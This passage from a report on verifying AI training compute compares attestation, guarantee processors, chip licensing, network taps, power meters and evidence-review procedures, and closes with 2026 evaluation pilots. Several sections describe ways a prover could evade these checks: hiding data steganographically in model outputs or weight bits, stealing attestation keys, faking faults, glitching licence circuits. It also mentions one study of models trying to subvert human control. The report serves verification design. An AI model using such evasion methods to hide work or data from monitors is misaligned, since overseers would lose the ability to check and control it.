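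The two views partly concern different timescales. Auditability can improve step by step, and it need not be perfect to deter cheating. A domestic regulator could already benefit from a cluster rented from an independent cloud company, with registered chips and guarded servers. For rival states, the case against relying on shared chips is stronger at present, because the memory weakness in current processors has no microcode fix and nobody can reliably check that an entire manufactured AI chip matches its design.

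Replacing those chips will take years. Ansari cites an estimate that governance features built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work on a more auditable chip began in October 2026 and followed that schedule, the chip would be in widespread use between 2032 and 2034. Even then, rivals would have to agree on who could make the chips and certify their keys.

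## Repurposed confidential computing compared with purpose-built hardware

If rival states cannot wait until the 2030s for a chip they both trust, they could install separate verification equipment around the chips already in data centres. The equipment might record network traffic, measure power use, or seal each accelerator in a case with a small computer that checks its work. Other proposals would change the accelerator itself so that it slows down without regular approval. Engineers would design all of these for verification, whereas attestation reports come from a security feature built for cloud customers.

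### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds two parts to an AI accelerator. A guarantee processor, which is a small separate computer, monitors how the owner uses the accelerator and signs statements about it. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. If the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the signing key so that the device can no longer sign statements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes making the whole design open source so that rival states can examine it.

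In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this an interlock.

1. The developer declares which accelerators will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the declared partners and uses them to send those partners an encryption key.
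3. During training, it encrypts everything that leaves its accelerator and logs what passes through.
4. It repeats a small share of the accelerator's calculations and compares the results.
5. The guarantee processors combine their logs into one signed statement, for example that the run used less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

For the fourth step, a guarantee processor with about half a percent of a Blackwell GPU's computing power could double-check one of the GPU's 192 processing units. The verifier would then not have to trust the accelerator's own reports of its work, which it relies on NVIDIA's firmware to provide under today's attestation.

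The enclosure is harder to build. One design embeds a wire mesh in the walls and triggers an alarm if its electrical resistance changes, with a battery to keep the sensors running when the power is off. A modern accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs are also a problem, because inspectors could not supervise the opening of a case after every fault. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's record of 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, the same number as in the example cluster. Sealing a whole rack with spare chips inside would reduce the number of repairs, but an attacker who defeated that one enclosure would reach dozens of GPUs.

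Small security modules with such enclosures already exist. *Technical Options* counts four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although someone broke an older IBM model. A state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is unknown.

Building a guarantee processor into new accelerators would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years. This includes one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier training. If manufacturers started in October 2026, the transition would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034.

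A replacement network card could bring some of the benefits to existing servers sooner. Modern cards contain processors and encryption circuits, and Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary in its cloud. But a network card handles only the traffic that leaves a server, so it would miss the NVLink traffic between GPUs within the server. A card can sometimes read GPU memory directly, but *Technical Options* noted in 2025 that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked other companies' devices from doing so. Combining such a card with confidential mode may therefore require NVIDIA's help.

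### Chips that need a licence

Offline licensing, which slows chips down unless they receive periodic approval, is mainly a way to enforce rules. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a GPU whose licence expires falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. At that speed, the example run would take more than 16 years instead of 60 days.

In a related design, the chip sends a nonce to the licensing authority, which returns a signed licence containing that nonce. To confirm that the licence is genuine, the chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer fixed in its circuits. It then adds to a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works.

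This design spreads about 10,000 copies of the licence-checking circuit across the chip, each controlling some essential function, so an attacker cannot simply disable one. Each copy needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that such small circuits have enough room for protection against power analysis and against voltage glitches, brief disturbances that make a chip skip a check.

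A licence can support a claim that the chip did no more work than its allowance permits. It does not show which model the chip trained, or even whether the chip used its full allowance. The authority could request that information before each renewal, as in the version by Baker and colleagues described earlier.

Some existing accelerators might be able to enforce licences after a firmware update. The chip vendor would have to write or approve the update, because secure boot rejects firmware without the vendor's signature. The owner would then have a strong reason to attack the signature check, and a well-timed voltage glitch can sometimes defeat it.

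### Recording traffic without trusting a shared chip

A network tap copies data from a cable. The design by Cankaya and colleagues, described earlier, puts one on a data centre's outside connection and sends the verifier only hashes. The difficult part is stopping the prover from hiding a message in the traffic and stopping the verifier's equipment from leaking the prover's secrets.

Data leaving the data centre would go through these steps:

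1. A device called an active warden overwrites parts of the packet headers that could hide a message, such as port numbers. The replacement values come from a coin-flip protocol.
2. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
3. The verifier's processor hashes the contents.
4. The prover's equipment retimes the stream of hashes and forwards it to the verifier.
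5. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, let each side check what the other's equipment sent.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each can check the other's output against its own calculations. Both sides have to accept the splitters, but these contain no software and are much easier to inspect than a chip. Both sides also need physical monitoring to rule out another cable, a radio link or signals sent over the power lines.

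The design is mainly meant for data centres that serve customer queries. In the example training run, a tap on the outside connection would record text going in and finished weights coming out, but not the gradients that the accelerators exchange. A developer could therefore train a second model without the tap detecting it, but would have to explain that model's weights when they left the building.

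A prover might hide the second model inside permitted output. Small rounding differences allow some variation in which tokens an AI system outputs, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could use this to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 GPUs each generated 2,000 tokens per second, the prover could send out 40 megabits of hidden data per second, or a terabyte in under three days. This is a worst case that assumes the prover controls all the output. By faking hardware failures at chosen moments, a prover could send only about a kilobit a day.

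The weights file itself could also contain hidden data. The example model has 400 billion parameters, so the lowest bit of each could together store 50 gigabytes. The altered model would probably still work. An exact rerun of the last training segment would expose the changed bits, but a rerun that allows for rounding errors might not.

No hardware version of this tap exists yet. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation processes 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre connection carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Others have built active wardens that work at 100 gigabits per second, so the speed looks achievable. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

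Taps on the links between accelerators would provide stronger evidence about training, but they would have to handle far more data, much of it encrypted. Baker and colleagues list developing suitable taps and checking the captured traffic as unsolved problems.

### Power meters and other analog sensors

An analog sensor measures a physical quantity, such as electric current or heat. A verifier could install a power meter on every rack, estimate how much power the declared work should use, and compare that estimate with the readings. The prover would have to alter the wiring or the meter to falsify a reading, and the meter would not need access to the weights or the data.

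Power readings alone give little information about the type of work. Ansari notes that AI training can look like climate simulation or financial modelling. Researchers have trained classifiers that recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using network and chip activity as well as power. But they tested the classifiers on ordinary workloads, not on workloads run by operators trying to deceive them.

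Small violations would also be hard to detect from power use. If each accelerator in the example cluster uses one kilowatt, including its share of the server, the cluster uses 16.4 megawatts. The 62 servers that could reach the limit in MIRI's draft agreement within 60 days account for half a megawatt, or 3 percent, so a 3 percent error in estimating the cluster's power use could conceal them. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

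Baker and colleagues would therefore combine sensors with partial re-execution. Reruns would show how much computation the declared jobs need, and for compute accounting the verifier would compare that amount with an independent total from the sensors. The verifier would still need a reliable way to predict how much power an efficient version of each job would use, which they consider an open problem.

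### A checking cluster with two owners

Taps produce hashes and meters produce totals, so something still has to compare them with the developer's private records. A mutually secured checking cluster, like the one that would rerun training segments, could make the comparison in a room that both sides guard. Only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", could leave the room.

The two sides do not need to agree on a trusted processor for this cluster either. A 2026 working draft of a low-trust verification system for rival states suggests giving each side its own machine to run the same check, and accepting the result only if both machines produce it. The machines should come from different suppliers and share as little software as possible, or a single flaw could affect both.

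Large calculations still need AI accelerators, though perhaps neither side fully trusts them. The draft proposes using a small, simple computer that gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the answer the prover recorded, so a compromised accelerator cannot copy it. The simple computer then compares the accelerator's answer with the recorded one.

The cluster might need only a few racks, because the verifier checks a random sample of records. Guards could therefore protect it much more strictly than a whole data centre. It would need that protection, because even a small leak could reveal a developer's most valuable secrets.

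Harack and colleagues propose combining such a facility with simple verification hardware in every covered data centre. They judge that states cannot verify compliance with detailed rules about data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They intend this as a cautious judgement, since they assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

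### The options side by side

Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms by readiness in April 2026. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working prototype or product, and a "near-term" one needs engineering but no fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear path to being built.

In the table, "measured" figures come from tests, "estimated" ones come from calculations or expert judgement, and "assumed" ones are targets or guesses about what developers would accept.

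| Question | Repurposed attestation | FlexHEG | Offline licensing | Taps and checking cluster | Sensors and checking cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which claims does it support? | Known software started on known chips. Workload certificates could add data and compute | The same, plus which chips exchanged data | Licensed chips stayed within their allowance | Recorded traffic matches the declared work | Total activity matches the declared jobs |
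| Whose hardware must the verifier trust? | The chip vendor's | The makers of the guarantee processor and enclosure | The chip vendor's | Its own processors, inspected optics and a monitored boundary | Its own meters and checking machines |
| Can it use installed chips? | Yes, on supported servers | Only as a retrofit | Perhaps, with new firmware | Yes | Yes |
| How soon? | Now for one server. No date for a full training cluster | 3.7–7.9 years if built into chips (estimated) | 5.5–8 years if it needs new chips (estimated) | Weeks or months to install (assumed). Five years for a full system (estimated) | Rough readings now. No date for precise checks |
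| What does it cost? | 1–63% of throughput when answering queries (measured) | 1–2% normally acceptable, 5% if required by regulation, 20% with high-level support (assumed) | Under 1% of the chip's transistors (estimated) | Below 10% of hardware cost, ideally below 1% (assumed) | No overall figure |
| What does the verifier learn? | Hashes and signed claims | Signed claims | When chips need approval | Hashes and check results | Power readings and check results |
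| Can it disable chips? | No | Optional | Yes | No | No |
| Ansari's rating | Requires R&D for evidence about training | Requires R&D | Requires R&D | No separate rating | Currently deployable for rough readings, near-term for identifying AI |

The low-trust draft sets the cost target for taps. If the example cluster cost $40,000 per accelerator, an assumed price that includes the servers, the whole cluster would cost about $655 million. The verification equipment would then have to cost less than $66 million, and ideally less than $6.6 million. The target is the most the designers want to spend, and it doesn't show that they can build the equipment for that price.

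Ansari's rating for attestation is partly out of date, since confidential computing now covers several GPUs and the *PAL\*M* prototype attests training on one machine. "Near-term" would be a fairer rating for small jobs, but no one has shown that attestation works for a run like the example. Ansari gives physical inspection the highest rating because inspectors can already visit data centres.

### Commercial demand and a mixed security record

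The strongest argument for repurposing confidential computing is that cloud customers and AI developers already pay for it, so chipmakers can spread the cost over millions of sales. Independent researchers also test the products, and a verifier can read about the attacks before relying on a product. On the technical side, Baker and colleagues think on-chip features offer the fullest view of what a chip is doing and may eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

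Repurposed confidential computing would benefit domestic regulators most. *Technical Options* suggests that the limited physical security of today's TEEs may be enough when a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. A whistleblower or a suspicious cloud provider could expose such an effort, and a regulator could then punish the company.

The history of security features on fast, complicated processors gives a rival state less reason for confidence. Ansari lists several attacks on Intel SGX, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that security is weak partly because chipmakers compete to release products quickly and most buyers cannot judge whether a design is secure. The demand that funds confidential computing can therefore also reward a company for releasing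 it before it is ready.

A purpose-built tap that only copies and hashes traffic can be far simpler than a GPU, and its designers can publish everything about it. This may make it more secure, but nobody has yet spent years attacking a production version, so a short list of known flaws is weak evidence of its security.

A device also loses some of its simplicity when it has to keep up with an accelerator. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory and up to 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting the NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3 percent of the chip's, and encrypting the memory traffic about 11 percent. A slower device farther from the accelerator is easier to build, but it can check less of the computation.

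### Installing and inspecting separate devices

Separate devices can work with chips from any vendor, and a verifier can replace a faulty one without replacing the accelerator. But somebody has to manufacture, install and guard them. The example cluster has 2,048 servers, so even one device per server means 2,048 devices that the owner could try to bypass or alter.

The factories also need checking. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices, including taking detailed images of the circuits. This gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. If a prover needed only 62 altered devices, one for each server it planned to misuse, the chance would fall to 6 percent. Aarne and Petrie would also assign devices to customers at random, which would make it difficult for a prover to obtain the altered ones.

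Rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor instead of sharing one. Every output would have to pass through both processors, and the accelerator would stop if they disagreed. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need protection, perhaps inside two nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. For illustration, Aarne and Petrie assume an overhead of 5 percent for one set of security measures and 10 percent for two.

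Each bloc could also make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. This does not work for guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict its rival's chips.

### The power to switch chips off

The threat of punishment may not deter a terrorist group that does not fear it or a state powerful enough to resist it. A chip that blocks the forbidden computation could prevent the violation and make it hard for a government to abandon its commitment quickly.

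Remote disablement could let one country shut down another's hospitals, companies or military systems. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities with member states' consent and has no remote switch to disable them. Ansari rates the technology as requiring R&D, but its political prospects as speculative because of concerns about sovereignty.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that a version of the hardware limited to verification gives states no new coercive power. This is true only if several features are left out. In one proposed configuration, a guarantee processor blocks the accelerator unless it receives a firmware update every three months. Whoever approves the updates could disable the chip by withholding one, even if the stated purpose was to fix security flaws.

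An enclosure's tamper alarm could destroy the accelerator by discharging capacitors into it or making permanent connections in its circuits. *Technical Options* considers evidence of tampering sufficient if the purpose is only to verify past work, so a system built for that purpose could omit the destructive mechanism. This would also prevent a false alarm from ruining an expensive chip.

If states want enforcement, requiring several governments to approve each change would limit abuse, but disagreement among them could delay an urgent security update.

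### A workable combination and who would build it

A domestic regulator could start with attestation. The chip vendor would supply the signed reports, the developer would add the training record, and an independent cloud company would provide its bills. A small checking cluster could rerun samples of the training. The regulator could also require cameras and seals on the servers, which would cost little compared with new chips.

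Attestation would be useful supporting evidence for rival states, but they would have to rely more on taps, meters and reruns. A developer might use the key theft described earlier to train a secret model with 10^24 FLOP on 62 servers while the rest of the cluster finishes the declared work.

The forged reports would pass an attestation check. The reruns might pass too, because the declared training happened. The power meters might show nothing unusual, since the developer declared all the servers busy. The secret model would still have to leave through the tap, and the declared records would not explain its file.

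The developer might then try to hide the model in the declared weights. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, 10^24 FLOP can train a model with about 91 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits per parameter, that model would take up 46 gigabytes and fit in the 50 gigabytes of space in the example model's lowest bits. An exact rerun of the final training segment would reveal the change, so the combination is much stronger if the developer makes its training deterministic.

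Different organisations would have to build the parts:

- **Chipmakers** would continue to develop attestation for their customers. NVIDIA could also allow an approved network card to work alongside its confidential mode.
- **Network equipment makers** could build the taps, with each side supplying the processors it relies on. Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting with one server, one tap and one checking machine.
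- **The two sides** would jointly inspect the meters and the boundary, and each would build half of the checking cluster.
- **An open-source project** could design a guarantee processor for later chips. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the flexHEG reports, but governments would have to fund much more work to reach production.

Baker and colleagues recommend voluntary pilots at AI companies and competitions in which security specialists try to defeat the equipment. They expect that it will remain possible to circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. Governments could increase demand by requiring tamper protection and attestation in the chips they buy for their own high-security data centres.

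Engineers can develop the different kinds of hardware in parallel. A demonstration tap takes months to engineer, while putting a guarantee processor inside every new accelerator takes years. If governments began a serious programme in October 2026 and the estimate from Harack and colleagues is right, they could verify compliance with detailed rules for data centres by late 2031. Built-in guarantee processors might not be in widespread use until late 2034.

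## Deciding whether to accept the evidence

An official who receives a workload certificate today cannot wait for better hardware and has to judge whether the evidence supports the developer's claim, refutes it or leaves it unproved. An unproved claim is not a breach, because honest developers also lose records.

### From certificate to verdict

The official can work in this order:

1. Write down the claim and work out how much hidden computation would make it false.
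2. Check the keys, signatures, nonces, measurements and log, and compare any reruns with the record. Every claim depends on these checks.
3. For a claim that needs completeness, add up what the evidence does not cover, such as missing reports, unexplained chip-hours and inputs of unknown origin.
4. If those gaps are too small to hide enough computation to make the claim false, accept it and note them.
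5. If they are large enough, ask for an explanation. Send inspectors if the explanation does not hold up.
6. If doubt remains after that, record the claim as unproved.

After the second step, a genuine record of enough work proves an "at least" claim. The table lists first responses to the most likely problems.

| Finding | Possible innocent cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A signature is invalid, or the vendor has revoked the key | A damaged file or an expired certificate | Ask for a replacement. Until it arrives, the certificate proves nothing |
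| A measurement matches no reference value | An update that nobody announced | Ask for an explanation and review the new code |
| Some servers sent no reports for part of the run | Faults and repairs | Ask for an explanation and count their capacity as a gap |
| A rerun differs from the record by more than the tolerance | Rounding, or a different software library | Repeat it on the original type of chip. Inspect if it fails again |
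| The log contradicts a hash collected during the run | A mistake in the verifier's own records | Check those records, then inspect |
| One chip's key signs reports from two machines at once | None that is likely | Inspect both machines |
| The developer has not accounted for its other clusters | Nobody required it to | Record an "at most" claim as unproved |
| A genuine record shows more compute than the limit | Some of the work may not count under the rule | Settle what counts. If the total is still too high, the claim is false |

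### When a fault looks like cheating

Suppose a server stops sending reports at 2 a.m. and returns with a valid one at 8 a.m. A technician may have restarted it with confidential mode off by mistake, or the GPU's driver may have crashed. Or the owner may have used other software to train a secret model during those six hours. In all three cases, the verifier sees a last log entry, a six-hour gap and a valid new report.

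A power meter can help show whether a server had crashed or was busy during a gap in the evidence. The server may have been working normally whether a careless technician or a dishonest owner caused the gap, so the meter can't show which of them did. A maintenance order written before the gap would support the innocent explanation, but it is weak evidence if the developer keeps the maintenance records itself.

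In a large cluster, such gaps happen every day. Suppose one chip in 2,000 fails to deliver a valid report for an innocent reason on an average day, which is close to the rate of interruptions Meta recorded while training Llama 3. In the example cluster, about eight of the 16,384 chips would then fail to report each day, adding up to about 490 gaps over the run. A day without gaps would come about once in ten years, so if every gap counted as a violation, every honest developer would be found in violation.

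If the official investigates only when 20 or more chips are missing on the same day, and chips fail independently, the chance of a false alarm during the 60 days is about 2 percent. A developer with no real faults could divert 19 chips every day without triggering an investigation, but those chips could perform at most 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic over the whole period, a tenth of the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

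However, chips often fail together. A broken switch can disconnect a whole rack, and a bad driver update can disable hundreds of servers. Suppose such failures trigger the alarm in a fifth of honest runs, one run in 100 is dishonest, and every dishonest run triggers the alarm. Out of 1,000 runs, there would be 10 true alarms and 198 false ones. The official should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of cheating.

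Repeated gaps on the same server are more informative. If 490 gaps fell at random across 2,048 servers, only about one run in 90 would include a server with five or more. Such a server is probably defective or misused, and inspectors can test it to help find out which.

The developer and verifier should agree on a normal fault rate before the run, ideally after a trial period without penalties. They also need a fixed series of steps for investigating anomalies, with more disclosure at each step and a finding at the end. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could keep blaming malfunctions, and a dishonest verifier could keep raising alarms to learn the developer's secrets.

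### When the risk of detection deters cheating

A verifier does not have to make cheating impossible. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell studied "covert adversaries", parties that are willing to cheat but do not want to be caught. Such a party has reason not to cheat if

$$p \cdot L > G$$

Here $p$ is the chance of being caught, $L$ is the resulting loss, and $G$ is the gain from cheating. If a secret model is worth $1 billion to a developer and the penalty is $3 billion, a detection chance above one third is enough.

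Cheating is also more likely to be detected in a longer run, because a covert cheater has to stay hidden throughout. If a scheme has an independent 5 percent chance of exposure each day, the chance of exposure within 60 days is about 95 percent. Several imperfect checks together can therefore deter cheating.

One of several weaknesses in this argument is that detection deters cheating only if the verifier can also show that the anomaly was deliberate. If the developer in the example could pass off half of all detections as faults, the verifier would need to detect cheating two thirds of the time instead of one third.

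The daily chances may not be independent either. A state can rehearse an attack on its own copy of the equipment and use it only once it works reliably. If the verifier's checks all miss that attack on the first day, they may miss it on every other day too.

The penalty can also depend on the gain. A government might expect a forbidden model to give it such a large military advantage that nobody could punish it afterwards. Raising the penalty on paper would not deter that government, or one that is ready to leave the agreement openly. Finally, deterrence depends on how likely the prover thinks it is to be caught, so an overconfident prover may cheat even when the odds are against it.

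### One certificate, two officials

Suppose two officials receive the same defective certificate for the example run. For the last 30 days, 62 of the 2,048 servers sent no valid reports. The developer says it kept these servers idle after a firmware update left them unable to attest. Their 496 accelerators could have performed 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time if they had run at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

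The first official works for a domestic regulator that can subpoena records. The developer claims that the model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Over the full 60 days, the cluster could have performed at most 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. That figure includes the 62 servers with missing reports, so the missing reports do not affect the claim. To exceed the limit, the developer would have needed another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from elsewhere. At the example run's pace, this would take about 7,000 accelerators another 60 days.

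An operation of that size should leave invoices, cloud bills, leases and electricity accounts, which the regulator can demand from the developer and its suppliers. It can also question employees separately. The regulator should still check the repair records for the 62 servers, because a false explanation would cast doubt on the developer's other statements. If the records agree and the certificate's other checks pass, the regulator can reasonably accept the claim.

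The second official represents a treaty partner with no subpoena power. The claim is that the developer did no undeclared run above 10^24 FLOP, and the gap is large enough to hide one. The repair records come from the party under suspicion, perhaps with its government's help, so the official needs evidence from equipment that the partner controls. If a trusted power meter shows that the 62 servers used almost no electricity, that resolves the doubt about this gap. If it shows that they used half a megawatt, the developer's explanation is false and an inspection is justified.

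Without a meter, inspectors who arrive two weeks later may find working servers and no trace of what the servers did during the gap. The official would then have to record the claim as unproved. The partner might have a satellite image or an informant's report that points to cheating, but be unwilling to reveal its source.

The treaty should therefore say in advance what happens when a claim remains unproved. If missing records had no consequences, a cheater would rather lose records than forge them. The treaty might, for example, require the developer to shut down the affected servers until both sides have replaced the firmware and verified the servers again.

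Harack (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI Verification*. He thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, including commercial models, but proposes the neutral data centre described earlier for state secrets.

### What organizations have tried

Several organizations have tested this kind of evidence with outside evaluators, mainly for evaluating finished models. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot worked as follows:

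1. Anthropic and the institute each provided a mock version of its asset, a model on one side and test data on the other.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions.
3. Both organizations reviewed and approved the code.
4. A TEE with an H100 GPU and an AMD processor passed attestation and received the model and data over an encrypted channel.
5. It ran the evaluation, released the result to the researcher and shut down.

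The test used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models, and the dataset was a five-row sample of biology data. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and preparing and approving the computation took the rest. Agreeing on reference values for a frontier training program would probably take much longer, because the program would have far more code and contain real secrets.

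Harack says the pilot's approach "could be applied at scale today", which is optimistic given what the pilot tested. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot used public assets and did not reach the main goal of protecting both sides' actual secrets.

A second pilot did use real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind in August. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an AI auditing organization, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, using unpublished prompts that Google could not see. The test ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on attestation to protect their prompts from Google.

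*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a way to publish a verifiable test result. A TEE loads the model and the auditor's tests, then signs a statement that links hashes of both to the score. A user can later check that a service is running the model that received that score.

Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to four bits per parameter, on CPUs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tested it on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. The compressed model generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU, and scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version.

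Running the model in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU, based on the paper's prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's introduction is for an ordinary CPU without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to be as small as five times with confidential GPUs. Anyone relying on the result also has to trust Amazon as the hardware vendor. Running the audit on several vendors' TEEs would let each party choose which vendor to trust, but a flaw in any of the TEEs could expose the secrets.

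For training, the nearest equivalents are the prototypes described earlier. AICert, Graphcore's design and *PAL\*M* each ran on a single machine.

| Trial | What ran | Main distance from the example run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK institute and Anthropic | GPT-2 on five rows of data | No training, and no real secrets |
| Google DeepMind and partners | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished prompts | No training |
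| *Attestable Audits* | An 8-billion-parameter model on CPUs | No training, and no confidential GPUs |
| *PAL\*M* | Attested training operations on one H100 | No links between servers, and 16,383 fewer accelerators |

The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, and plans to use the results to inform voluntary standards.

### What the 2026 commitments require

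In autumn 2026, AI companies and governments made several commitments on outside scrutiny and cooperation. None of the published terms described here requires hardware attestation, a signed record of training compute or an account of a developer's chips.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could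 later include technical evidence.

Evaluators embedded in a company may be more useful to a verifier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it cannot publish, and says it is instead giving evaluators deep access to its information. METR might therefore be able to compare a workload certificate with internal records. However, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic can ask METR to remove model architecture details from its publications. Without those details, outsiders could not recalculate a FLOP figure from the model's design.

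OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. An auditor would need the same materials to check a training record, but these assessors have other tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study in which six people examined whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

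Critics say the access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

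The US–China talks are even further from verifying training runs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September statements, which establish a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would also cover best practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump and Xi then agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. The two countries would have to agree on a limit before either could demand a workload certificate proving that the other had complied with it.
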